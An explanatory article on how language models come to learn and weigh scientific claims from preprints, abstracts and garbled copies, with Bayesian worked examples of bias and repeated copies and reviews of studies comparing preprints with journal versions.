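# How language models should weigh scientific claims from abstracts, preprints and corrupted copies

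## How scientific papers reach language models

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, having learned from an enormous body of documents which pieces tend to follow which. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now ask them scientific and medical questions that they would once have taken to a textbook or a search engine. The answers draw on published research, but the text behind an answer is often a substitute for the finished paper, such as an early draft, a short summary, a newspaper's account, or a scan with a column out of place. How far to trust a claim depends partly on the evidential status of the report it comes from, meaning whether other scientists reviewed the report, whether a journal has since withdrawn it, whether the text is complete, and whether it is the original or a copy.

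### One paper and its copies

In an invented trial, researchers give 120 adults with mildly raised blood pressure either a plant extract or a placebo for eight weeks. At the end, blood pressure in the extract group has changed by −4.0 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) relative to placebo. The researchers post their manuscript on a preprint server, a public website for preprints, which are papers that have not yet gone through a journal's peer review. Servers screen submissions lightly. In *Preprints in the Age of AI*, Preprints.org's editorial office (2026) describes a basic check that centres on publication ethics, and says servers should label every preprint as not peer reviewed.

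Then the paper goes to a journal, where two referees ask what happened to the 19 people who dropped out. The authors redo the analysis with those people included, and the effect shrinks to −2.5 mmHg, with a margin of error that includes zero. The journal version reports this new result. Referees are there to catch such problems, but the preprint stays online with its −4.0, so two texts now exist with much the same title and different results.

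An abstract database adds the journal version next. It stores the title and a summary of perhaps 250 words, but not the methods, the results tables or the discussion of dropouts. Thelwall (2026) notes in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* that copyright law and paywalls can keep full texts away from a model unless its developer pays for a licence. The model may therefore have the paper only through its abstract or a blog post about it. Having the summary without the rest is called abstract-only access. The missing material is mostly qualifications, and in many fields the abstract also words the main result more strongly than the discussion does.

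A corrupted copy is a repost, scan, translation or machine summary that changes what the authors wrote. For example, a reporter writes a story headlined "Plant extract lowers blood pressure". The reporter may well have worked from the preprint, months before peer review, and has little reason to revisit the story afterwards. The story turns adults with mildly raised blood pressure into "people" and leaves out the margin of error. Then a health blog reposts the story, or a file-sharing site hosts the PDF, without the date, version number or preprint label. If the journal later retracts the paper (formally withdraws it), the notice appears on the journal's site, but the repost stays unchanged. Finally, a chatbot condenses the repost into two sentences and somebody publishes them on the web, where they are available to the next model.

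### How much unreviewed text there is

Preprint submissions are growing very fast. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which announced a new submission limit at arXiv, Boboris reported that arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and volunteer moderators, whose checks are not peer review, also received almost 9,000 support tickets in that last month. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

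The limit is fairly easy to get around. It applies to the person who submits and not to the co-authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the policy, objects that it ties the pace of the scientific record to how many hours volunteers have, and that rejected submissions count towards the limit of two. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, the first month under the cap, which was another record. That figure counts submissions, some of which moderators turn away. One month can't settle whether the cap works, since nobody knows what the figure would have been without it.

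Coverage of the announcement shows how a detail can change as it is repeated. Avasthi writes that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026), in a news story for 404 Media, attributes the sixfold growth to "the computer science category", which is far broader. Gault's version is probably wrong. Total submissions rose by about 19,800, so unless other fields shrank, computer science could have had at most about 4,000 submissions in September 2024. That is under a fifth of the total, which is implausibly low for the server's largest field. A model that learned the figure from the news story would repeat a probable error from a reputable outlet, with nothing in the wording to reveal it.

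### Stored knowledge and context

Most of what a model can write about science comes from pretraining. Developers collect web pages, books and papers and cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more likely. The process repeats over trillions of tokens. The model's stored knowledge is whatever it can write afterwards without looking anything up.

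No step in this procedure files a claim under its source. Suppose the finding about the plant extract appears in the preprint, in forty news stories and in a few hundred reposts. Each copy nudges the weights towards finishing "the extract lowers" with "blood pressure", and the nudges pile up in the same set of numbers. Three hundred copies of one trial can therefore have much the same effect as a large literature, and the model has no record to consult that would tell the two apart. (Developers do strip out duplicates, but a rewritten news story is not a duplicate in the sense their software looks for.)

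A model can learn where a claim came from if the claim and its source appear together in enough documents. Many models can connect the double helix with Watson and Crick, for example. But that link is itself a learned pattern, and a news story that credits only "scientists" doesn't teach it. Models have more trouble learning a claim's evidential status. A "not peer reviewed" label helps only if it remained in the text after the page was cleaned and was close enough to the claim for the model to associate the two. A retraction notice is a separate document, usually short, and websites copy it far less often than the original finding. If it appears after the developers collected their data, it has no effect on the model's stored knowledge.

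*Preprints in the Age of AI* adds that a preprint, a journal article and a conference paper may look alike to a program trained on patterns in text. This is an argument without measurements, made by a preprint server in response to criticism of preprints. It is still plausible, since a preprint and its journal version share most of their sentences.

The other route is retrieval. When a user asks a question, software searches the web or a database and adds the pages it finds to the model's context, the text the model is given along with the question. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) note in *The SMeL Test* that earlier systems typically drew on small, vetted collections, whereas assistants that browse the web have to cope with arbitrary documents. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, advised some users shortly after release to put glue on pizza, apparently because of joke posts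 on Reddit.

A page supplied in context usually comes with its address, often with a date, and sometimes with a label. The model can use these details, which pretraining tends to lose, to assess the page. But the page may still be an abstract or a repost. A model can also mix the two routes in one answer, putting a number it learned in pretraining next to a link to a page that doesn't contain it.

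### What a PDF loses on the way to text

Papers mostly circulate as PDF files. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) describe PDF as "a page-layout format, not a data format". The file specifies where marks go on a page, but it doesn't have to record that one column continues in the next or that a number belongs to a certain row. Conversion software has to work this out from the characters stored in the file or from an image of the page. A scanned paper may have only the image.

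Two-column pages are a common source of errors. Some programs miss the gap between the columns and read straight across, joining half a sentence from the left to half a sentence from the right, as *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) describes. The best-known phrase traced to this error is the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy".

Signs can also be lost or changed when a paper is converted to text. Some publishers print "<", ">" and "=" as small images, which don't carry over into text, according to *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. *statcheck is flawed by design* (2024) gives an example of an equals sign that became the digit 5. *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists minus signs that were dropped or added, and a column heading that changed from 2023 to 2022, which misdates everything under it. In *How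 Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), one converter turns a printed 42% into 43%. These errors are worse than gibberish because the result looks plausible. If the minus sign is dropped from the invented trial's −2.5 mmHg, the table reports that the extract raises blood pressure.

Foppiano, Khamassi and Gupta (2026), in *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID*, measured conversion errors in ordinary modern papers. They took 4,521 open-access articles for which the publisher supplies a structured text file as well as a PDF, ran the PDFs through six converters, and compared each output with the publisher's text. The word error rate is the number of words a converter substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in the publisher's text.

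| Converter | Word error rate, 1,926 bioinformatics articles | Word error rate, 2,595 materials science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GROBID | 14% | 12% |
| GROBID+PP (the version Foppiano and colleagues built) | 10% | 10% |
| Docling | 14% | 37% |
| MinerU | 10% | 20% |
| olmOCR | 12% | 9% |
| dots.ocr | 11% | 6% |

Many of the errors counted in a 10% error rate are misplaced word boundaries that a reader would hardly notice, such as a stray space inside a chemical formula or a hyphen left over from a line break. The rate therefore does not mean that one fact in ten is wrong. However, the comparison covers no scans and leaves out tables and displayed equations, which contain a good share of a paper's numbers.

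In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) score software that converts scans to text using pass-or-fail checks of whether a given phrase appears, whether a table cell has the right neighbours, and whether one passage comes before another. Their system passed 84.9% of the checks on tables, 83.7% on multi-column pages and 47.7% on old scans. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) reran the benchmark on the same system and got scores within a point of these. The best rival system that Poznanski and colleagues list passed 50.4% of the checks on old scans, so all the listed systems handled older literature poorly at the time.

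Their checks also reward a converter for deleting page headers and footers, and olmOCR 2 passes 96.1% of the header and footer checks. Users usually want this text removed, since it can otherwise put the journal's name in the middle of a sentence. But if a preprint's "not peer reviewed" notice is in the header, a converter trained this way will tend to remove it too. This is an inference from how the scoring works, and Poznanski and colleagues did not test it.

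After extracting a paper's text, software still has to match each number to what it describes. Manoj and colleagues used a language model to collect measurements of an optical property from published papers, then ran automatic checks on the results. Of the 112 values from three benchmark papers that passed the checks, 30 were defective. In a diagnostic check of an earlier run, nearly half of the false entries were correct numbers recorded in the wrong field. Three papers are a small sample, and the defect count doesn't separate conversion errors from the language model's own.

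Having a second program read the same PDF is a limited safeguard, because the two can agree by reproducing the same error in the file's text layer. Arróyave, Saal and Shin (2026) warn of this in *ORCHID*, for which they extracted about 73,500 thermodynamic values with paired readings. They checked values with suspicious signs against images of the pages.

### Truth, attribution and status

Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "A peer-reviewed trial found that the extract lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg." Someone who asks whether this is right may be asking any of three questions.

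- **Truth:** does the extract lower blood pressure by about 4 mmHg? That depends on human bodies and not on any document. One small trial leaves it open.
- **Attribution:** did the authors report it? In the preprint, yes. In the journal version, which is the one the answer points to, they reported 2.5 and could not rule out zero.
- **Status:** is the source what the answer makes it out to be? No, because the 4 comes from a text that no referee had approved.

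Any combination of answers is possible. A retracted paper can contain a true claim, and a model can quote a respectable journal article word for word and pass on something false. Thelwall distinguishes three kinds of certainty. Epistemic certainty is how well the evidence supports a claim, linguistic certainty is how strongly the authors word it, and social certainty is how widely other researchers accept it. Attributing a claim correctly includes preserving its linguistic certainty. If the authors wrote "may lower" and the chatbot writes "lowers", it has attributed to them something they didn't report, even if the extract turns out to work.

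The same split applies to calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Of all the claims to which a calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% hold. In symbols, write *Y* = 1 when a claim holds and *Y* = 0 when it doesn't. The model is calibrated if, for every probability *p* that it states,

P(*Y* = 1 | stated probability = *p*) = *p*.

*Y* differs between the questions. For truth, *Y* = 1 if the claim is true of the world, and finding out may take years and better studies. For attribution, *Y* = 1 if the version of the paper that the answer cites makes the claim at the same strength as the answer, which anyone with the full text can check. For status, *Y* = 1 if the paper has the status the model assumes (for example, reviewed and not retracted) on the day of the answer, which the journal's records will usually show.

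A model can be well calibrated about what papers report without being well calibrated about whether the findings are true. Suppose it reports one finding from each of 100 papers and gives each a confidence of 95%. If 95 of the findings are in the papers as described, it is calibrated on attribution. If only 60 hold up in later research, 95% is 35 points too high as the chance that a finding is true. A user who asks "how sure are you?" rarely specifies which of the two they want, and can't tell from a bare percentage which one they got.

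## How much a doubtful report should change a belief

A reader can settle what a paper claims by opening it, but can only estimate the probability that the claim is true. A new report should raise or lower that probability by an amount that depends on how the report came about. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives that amount. The arithmetic is easy to do by hand, and most of the disagreement about preprints and bad copies is about which numbers to use.

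### One positive trial

Suppose that about one in five of the plant extracts researchers test lowers blood pressure. Before seeing any results, a reader would then give the claim that the plant extract lowers blood pressure a probability of 20%. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the prior odds (the odds before the evidence) are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4.

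Then a trial reports a positive result. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely that report is if the extract works than if it doesn't:

Bayes factor = P(positive report | extract works) / P(positive report | extract doesn't work).

Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, which are the reader's odds after taking the report into account.

Suppose the trial has a power of 0.8, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if there is one. Its false-positive rate is 0.05, so a useless extract has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. A positive result then has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.05 = 16, which raises the odds that the extract works from 1:4 to 4:1, and the probability from 20% to 80%. If 200 of 1,000 extracts work, such trials would be expected to give 160 correct positives and 40 false ones.

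The final probability depends heavily on how likely the claim was before the report. If only one extract in a hundred worked, the same trial, with its factor of 16, would raise the probability that the extract works from 1% to 14%.

### Bias in the original report

A factor of 16 is right only if the researchers report a positive result exactly when a sound analysis would have produced one. In the invented preprint, the researchers left out 19 dropouts, and a result that should have been null (no clear effect) came out positive.

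Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), adds a bias term, *u*, to the arithmetic for such cases. It is the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers present as findings because of how they designed, analysed or wrote up the study. It excludes errors due to chance, which the false-positive rate already covers.

Suppose *u* is 0.2, so a fifth of would-be null results turn into positive reports. If the extract works, the chance of a positive report rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. If it doesn't work, the chance rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. The Bayes factor falls from 16 to 0.84/0.24 = 3.5, and the posterior probability falls from 80% to 47%. Of the 1,000 extracts, 168 that work and 192 that don't would now have positive reports.

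Ioannidis writes the same calculation with *R* for the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field tests (here 1/4), 1 − β for power and α for the false-positive rate. The share of positive findings that are true is then

([1 − β]*R* + *u*β*R*) / (*R* + α − β*R* + *u* − *u*α + *u*β*R*),

which again comes to 47%. This formula is itself easy to corrupt. One plain-text copy of the article's web page has lost a minus sign, so "*u* − *u*α" has become "*uu*α". Anyone who puts these numbers into the damaged version gets 80%, almost exactly the answer for a trial with no bias.

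Ioannidis assumes that *u* is the same for true and false claims because researchers usually can't know which are which. This may be wrong, since a real effect that narrowly misses significance is presumably easier to turn into a positive report than no effect at all. But it makes little difference here. Even if every missed true effect became a positive report, the factor would only be 1/0.24, or about 4.2, and the posterior 51%, because 24% of false claims would still be reported as positive.

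The probability that a reported finding is true varies widely with the type of study. Ioannidis estimates it at about 85% for a well-run randomised trial with good power and a 50% prior. For a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology, with ten false relationships for each true one, it is about 20%. It is close to zero when researchers screen tens of thousands of genes for the few dozen that contribute to a disease. Ioannidis calculated these figures from plausible inputs he chose, so the title "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" is a conclusion from a model, not a count of false papers.

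### Bad copies and repeated copies

Many readers and language models have only a copy of the report. Suppose that conversion errors, careless rewrites and poor summaries garble 30% of copies so badly that they show a positive result half the time, whatever the truth. The chance of a positive copy is then 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.738 if the extract works and 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.318 if it doesn't. A positive copy now multiplies the odds that the extract works by only about 2.3, which gives a posterior of 37%. The factor falls because garbled copies add 0.15 to both chances, which raises the smaller one by a larger proportion.

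Suppose that ten websites report the claim, all based on the same trial of 120 people. A reader who treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 2.3 ten times, or by more than 4,000 in total, and end up over 99.9% sure that the extract works.

The mistake is in the multiplication. For two websites, A and B, the correct factor is

[P(A positive | works) / P(A positive | doesn't)] × [P(B positive | A positive, works) / P(B positive | A positive, doesn't)].

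If B reposts whatever A posts, B is equally likely to repost A's report whether or not the extract works. The right-hand bracket therefore equals 1, and so does the bracket for every later repost, so ten reposts of one copy leave the reader's belief that the extract works at 37%.

Copies that people make separately from the original add a little evidence, because they are unlikely to be garbled in the same way. If two of them agree, the factor rises to 3.2, and if ten agree, it reaches its limit of 3.5. By then the reader can be confident about what the original report claimed, but has learned nothing more about blood pressure. A second trial by a different team, with the same power and an equal but unrelated bias, would raise the combined factor to 3.5 × 3.5, or about 12, and the posterior to 75%.

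| What the reader has | Bayes factor | Probability that the extract works |
|---|---|---|
| One positive trial without bias | 16 | 80% |
| One positive trial with *u* = 0.2 | 3.5 | 47% |
| One copy of that trial's report | 2.3 | 37% |
| Ten reposts of that copy | 2.3 | 37% |
| Ten copies made separately from the report | 3.5 | 47% |
| Ten copies wrongly counted as independent trials | over 4,000 | over 99.9% |

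Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that dependent opinions always add nothing. The formula also allows for exceptions. A science blogger who checks papers before passing them on might repost 60% of the positive reports that are true and 40% of those that are false. The repost would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, even though the blogger ran no trial. A copy therefore adds support for a claim only if whoever made it would have been less likely to pass the claim on if it were false. A site that reposts press releases automatically adds no support, because it would repost them either way.

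People are bad at telling independent agreement from repetition of a single source, and repetition also sways language models. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether the agreement came from independent primary sources or from a single one.

### When the label stops mattering

A "not peer reviewed" label is useful mainly as a clue to how biased a report is likely to be. Suppose, using invented values, that *u* averages 0.1 in reviewed trials and 0.3 in unreviewed ones. The factors are then 5.7 and 2.6, and the posteriors are 59% and 39%, so the label lowers the posterior by 20 percentage points for a reader who has only the abstract.

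But a competent reader with the protocol and the data can look for the bias directly. If the authors followed their plan and counted everyone, the factor is 16, and it is 16 for the preprint as much as for the journal article. If the reader puts the dropouts back in and the effect disappears, the evidence is now a null result, with a factor of 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. The probability falls to 5%, again whatever the label. In the language of probability theory, the methods and data screen off the label:

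P(works | methods, data, label) = P(works | methods, data).

This holds only as far as the reader's access and skill allow. Readers usually can't tell from a paper that its authors measured six other outcomes and dropped them, or that they made up the data. A retraction should therefore count for more than a missing review, because the journal may have acted on an investigation whose findings nobody could have worked out from the text.

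Access to data and code is often poor. Collins and Alexander (2022), in *Reproducibility of COVID-19 pre-prints*, searched pandemic preprints for keywords indicating open data or code. They found neither in 75% of those on arXiv, 67% on bioRxiv (for biology) and 79% on medRxiv (for medicine). A keyword search misses shared data described in unusual wording, but the real figures are probably still high. Readers of most of these papers had to rely on the label and the authors' own account.

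Even experienced people find it hard to judge which claims will hold up. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) asked groups of people to predict which claims would replicate, meaning that a new study of the same question would again find the effect. After discussion, experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%. Since 19 of the 29 claims replicated, answering "yes" every time would have scored 66%. The starting prices of a prediction market, which the researchers set using only the original studies' p-values, scored 76%. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect.) With only 29 claims, three more or fewer correct answers change a score by ten points, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the result suggests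 that a study's p-value can be as useful as a lot of general expertise for predicting whether a claim will replicate.

### Should readers discount everything unreviewed?

A blanket discount gives every unreviewed report less weight, whatever it contains. There is a reasonable case for one, since almost anyone can post a manuscript and preprint servers hold many papers that no journal will ever publish. Scimex's *Around half of COVID-19 preprint papers end up being published* reports that European researchers followed up 3,343 preprints that appeared on medRxiv in 2020. By October 2022, journals had published 1,742 of them, or 52.1%. The share had barely moved in seven months, so most of the others will probably never be published. The remaining 48% were not all rejected, since some authors never submit to a journal, but a reader who finds a preprint in its first week can't tell whether a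 journal will publish it. A fixed discount also takes little work to apply, which matters if software has to handle thousands of papers that nobody will check.

The main counterargument is that peer review is a weak filter. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) presents SCORE's replications of 274 positive claims from 164 journal papers. The replications were large, with a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. They found a significant effect in the same direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper counts once. Earlier projects did no better. The New York Times (2026) reports replication rates of 39% for 100 psychology papers and under half for 50 cancer-biology experiments, and *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* found 28% in its field. These rates suggest that a paper's field may be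 a better guide to its reliability than whether it passed review.

Peer review may be becoming a weaker filter. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software and flagged 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated. Detectors can be wrong, and an AI-generated review isn't necessarily bad. But the label "peer reviewed" is less informative if nobody knows which person or model did the reviewing.

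The COVID-19 preprints are the most direct test, because the SCORE teams replicated them by the same methods as the journal papers. Of the 29 replication attempts, 19 (66%) succeeded, a higher rate than for the journal papers. I would not conclude from this that preprints are more reliable.

The sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 80%. Its topics also differ from those in the journal sample, and replicators chose claims they had the time and skills to test. Marcoci and colleagues excluded six replications for low power, and including them makes the count 20 out of 35, or 57%. The data don't show any sign that these preprints were worse.

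A failed replication also doesn't show that a claim is false. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed SCORE's data and concluded that one original study and one replication often hold too little information for a verdict. When they pooled each pair, they rejected "no effect at all" in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases, depending on the method. Many of the effects are probably real but much smaller than originally reported. In SCORE the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A reader might therefore reasonably believe that the extract lowers blood pressure somewhat, but not by the full 4 mmHg.

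In the worked example, someone who ignores all positive preprints avoids 192 false claims but also misses 168 true ones. Ignoring a report means giving it a factor of 1, which leaves the belief at 20%, when even a report with substantial bias should raise it to 47%. A discount should therefore reduce the factor without bringing it down to 1, and its size should depend on how much worse unreviewed reports are in that field. One indication of this is how often preprints change before journal publication.

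### Missing null results and Chauhan's index

The literature as a whole is also affected by publication bias, meaning that positive results are more likely to be published than null ones. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) found that strong results from a set of social science experiments were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up.

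Missing null results matter more than one might expect. In the worked example with *u* = 0.2, the chance of a null report is 0.16 if the extract works and 0.76 if it doesn't, so a null report multiplies the odds that it works by 0.21. Bias of this kind makes null reports rarer but doesn't weaken the ones that remain. One positive and one null report together therefore bring the probability down to 16%, below where it started, while a model given only the positive report stays at 47%.

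Ioannidis also argues that a positive result is weaker evidence when many teams study the same topic. If ten teams run unbiased trials of a useless extract, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If journals publish only that one, the report should multiply the odds that the extract works by about 2.5 instead of 16.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, applies this to "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and draft papers with little human help. Chauhan defines the null result gap as

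Δ = P(the literature presents a claim as positive) − P(the claim is true or replicates),

where both probabilities are for claims in the published literature. For psychology, Chauhan takes 92% positive and 36% replicating, which gives a gap of 0.56. (The 36% comes from the same 100 studies as the newspaper's 39%, by a different measure of success.) The rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35.

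Chauhan argues that an AI scientist widens the gap at three stages. Retrieval favours papers that support the hypothesis in the query, the language model makes mixed evidence sound consistent, and an automated reviewer rewards confident, novel claims. Chauhan gives these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 and calls the product, about 2.18, the amplification index.

Chauhan acknowledges that nobody has measured these multipliers in a working system and describes them as cautious settings based on related research, but that research is only loosely connected to them. Chauhan bases the retrieval multiplier partly on the finding by Franco and colleagues, which concerns what gets published. The gap already includes that effect, so it shouldn't be counted again. For automated review, Chauhan cites evidence that a model asked to compare two answers tends to choose the one presented first. This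 is a real flaw, but it doesn't favour positive findings over null ones.

To show that the exact values don't matter, Chauhan lowers the multipliers to 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, for an index of 1.52, and then to 1.1 each, for 1.33. This test is weaker than it looks because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so no permitted values could represent a system that narrows the gap. If retrieval looked for failed replications and had a multiplier of 0.6, the index would be 0.94.

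It is also unclear what the index multiplies. Chauhan uses the same symbol for 2.18 and for 2.18 × 0.56 = 1.22, and says that 1.22 is an index, not a probability. But a gap between two probabilities can't be larger than 1. In psychology the limit is lower. If 92% of claims already appear as positive, a system that presented all of them as positive would widen the gap by 8 percentage points, from 0.56 to 0.64, making it about 1.14 times as large. Even the lowest setting, 1.33, is possible only if the system also favours claims that are less likely than average to be true, which it might, but that would need separate evidence.

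The gap looks smaller in newer data. In a subsample of 200 papers from the SCORE project, 89.6% of claims were statistically significant. Compared with the 49.3% of papers that replicated, that is a gap of about 0.40. If "true" means only that the effect isn't zero, the pooled estimates from van Aert and colleagues would imply a gap between 0.08 and 0.30.

The claim that a system inherits the bias of what it reads holds up, but the more specific claim of a doubling doesn't. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control wears it out. Many early studies supported it, but a large replication across several laboratories in 2016 found little sign of it. Even without any doubling, a system that retrieves only the early papers could propose new research on ego depletion, with real citations and no invented facts.

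The same goes for what Chauhan calls replication laundering, in which one AI system makes a claim, another cites it, and the citation then looks like confirmation. This is the same mistake as with the ten websites, except that each copy looks like a research paper. Chauhan acknowledges there is no direct evidence of it yet.

Chauhan proposes databases of null results, disclosure of what a system was trained on, and a score that penalises uncritical use of retracted papers. To measure the multipliers, researchers could build collections of papers with a known share of null results and measure how each stage changes that share. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* suggests comparing medical fields to see whether models make larger errors where the published success rate is furthest above the rate in trial registries. This would be easier than building collections, but the results would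 be harder to interpret because medical fields also differ in how much text a model can learn from.

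## Preprints against journal versions, abstracts against full texts

Researchers can compare preprints with their journal versions to measure how much they changed, and they can compare abstracts with full texts in much the same way. They increasingly use language models to read the papers, which allows very large samples but adds a source of error.

### From preprint to journal

*Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication across 72,644 biomedical studies* (2026), the biggest of these comparisons, matched bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions using DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers and preprint servers assign to papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, picked out one primary and two secondary claims from the abstracts of each pair and rated each claim as unchanged, slightly revised or substantially revised. It also rated whether the wording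 had become more cautious, more confident or neither.

The primary claim was unchanged in 39.8% of pairs, slightly revised in 50.0% and substantially revised in 10.2%. Claims became more cautious in 8.4% of cases and more confident in 4.2%. The claim in the invented trial of the plant extract would count as substantially revised.

Four people rated 550 of the pairs to check the model's work. The study reports their agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce:

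κ = 1 − Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub>*O*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub>*E*<sub>ij</sub>.

Here *O*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of pairs that one rater puts in category *i* and the other in category *j*, *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance, and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the squared distance between the categories. Confusing "unchanged" with "substantially revised" therefore counts four times as much as confusing it with "slightly revised". Agreement was 0.67 between the model and the raters and 0.76 among the raters, so the model was a slightly worse rater than another person would have been.

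The study is a preprint, and two researchers have posted critical reviews of it on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints. One of them objects to the study's conclusion that bioRxiv preprints may be a reliable early source of biomedical knowledge. The sample contains only preprints that a journal later published, and those that no journal published may be much worse.

The study cites an older estimate that journals publish 65 to 70% of preprints. If that still holds, roughly 60% of all preprints reach a journal with the main claim intact or slightly revised, and about 7% with a substantially different claim. The remaining third have no journal version to compare.

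The same reviewer doubts the hedging result. In a subset of 470 pairs on which most of the human raters agreed, the raters found a shift in 52 and the model found one in 120. Even if the model caught every shift the raters saw, it reported at least 68 that they didn't. The model also found shifts in 25.5% of these pairs but in only 12.6% of the full set, which is odd.

The two-to-one ratio of cautious to confident shifts might still be right. If the false alarms are split equally between the two, the true ratio is higher, because adding the same number to both sides pulls a ratio towards one. But if the model tends to mistake added detail for added caution, its errors could have produced the ratio. I think cautious shifts are probably more common, but I wouldn't rely on the percentages.

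The other reviewer on PREreview, who assessed the paper for a journal, has a more basic worry about how the model identified claims. It apparently processed both abstracts together to find the main claim of the pair. Suppose the preprint claims that the extract lowers blood pressure, but the journal abstract drops this and claims only that the extract was well tolerated. The model might pick a minor point about tolerability because it appears in both abstracts, and rate the claim unchanged. According to the review, the human raters seem to have found that one claim had replaced another in around 7% of cases. Someone could test for this problem by extracting the claims from each version separately and seeing whether agreement falls. Until then, 10.2% is more likely to be too low than too high.

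The comparison is also limited to abstracts, so a claim could count as unchanged even if referees made the authors correct a table, add an analysis or admit a limitation in the discussion.

The share of substantial revisions fell from 17% to 5.7% over the years in which authors posted the preprints. This puzzled the journal's reviewer, and the study doesn't discuss why it happened. Part of the fall may come from the sample. The study also found that substantial revisions were more common when more time passed between preprint and publication. A preprint from 2025 can be in the sample only if a journal published it quickly, so the recent years contain mostly papers that needed little revision, while those that need more may still be under review.

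The changes between a preprint and its journal version also don't measure what peer review contributes. Authors may revise because referees asked them to, because readers of the preprint wrote in, or because they kept working on the paper, and comparing the two versions doesn't show which. A claim that stays the same may also be wrong in both versions, since referees seldom repeat an experiment.

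### A comparison that changed on its own way to a journal

An earlier study of the same question, from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, is a small example of version drift, in which a number changes between versions of one paper. In their preprint, Polka and colleagues (2021) reported major changes to the conclusions of 15% of COVID-19 preprints and 6% of other preprints. In the journal version, the figures are 17.2% and 7.2%.

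In both versions, most conclusions held, and those about COVID-19 changed more than twice as often as the others. This suggests that models should discount preprints more heavily when researchers are in a hurry. But a chatbot that gives the figure as 15% and links to the journal article has misattributed it.

### Retractions

*Tracking claim changes* also finds that journals retracted papers with a preprint less often than papers without one. The journal's reviewer complains that the study doesn't clearly explain how it chose the papers without a preprint. This matters because papers with preprints tend to be more recent, so journals have had less time to retract them. Authors who post their work early may also be more careful, and anyone selling fabricated papers has little reason to post them before a journal accepts them. The result doesn't support the idea that preprints lead to worse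 papers, but it doesn't show that posting a preprint improves a paper either.

*Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences* is a separate study of what happens to a preprint when a journal retracts the paper. The study checked the journal versions of preprints on three servers against Retraction Watch's database and found 30 retractions, or 0.01% of everything on the servers. That percentage is hard to interpret because the total includes preprints that no journal published and so none could retract. The average time from publication to retraction was 278 days, against 839 for articles overall, but this may also partly reflect how recent the papers were.

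The preprint servers clearly noted only 11 of the 30 retractions, so a model that retrieved one of the other 19 preprints could read the whole page carefully and still not learn that the journal had retracted the paper. Only one of the retracting journals acknowledged that a preprint existed. In 63% of cases, the type of retraction suggested that the conclusions were no longer reliable.

### Stronger claims in the abstract

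Many models get only the abstract, so it matters whether claims are stronger in abstracts than in the papers they summarise. Thelwall tested this by giving GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the full text of articles and asking it to rate how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). The model had to state the main result first, which made the three scores less likely to refer to different claims.

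The articles came from eight journals published by MDPI, in fields from agronomy and electronics to healthcare and the humanities. Of 34,073 articles, 14,149 had an abstract, a discussion, a conclusion and a full set of scores. In six journals, claims were weakest in the discussion and strongest in either the abstract, as in *Healthcare* and the chemistry journal *Molecules*, or the conclusion. The three sections scored about the same in the humanities and social science journals, though only 193 humanities articles qualified.

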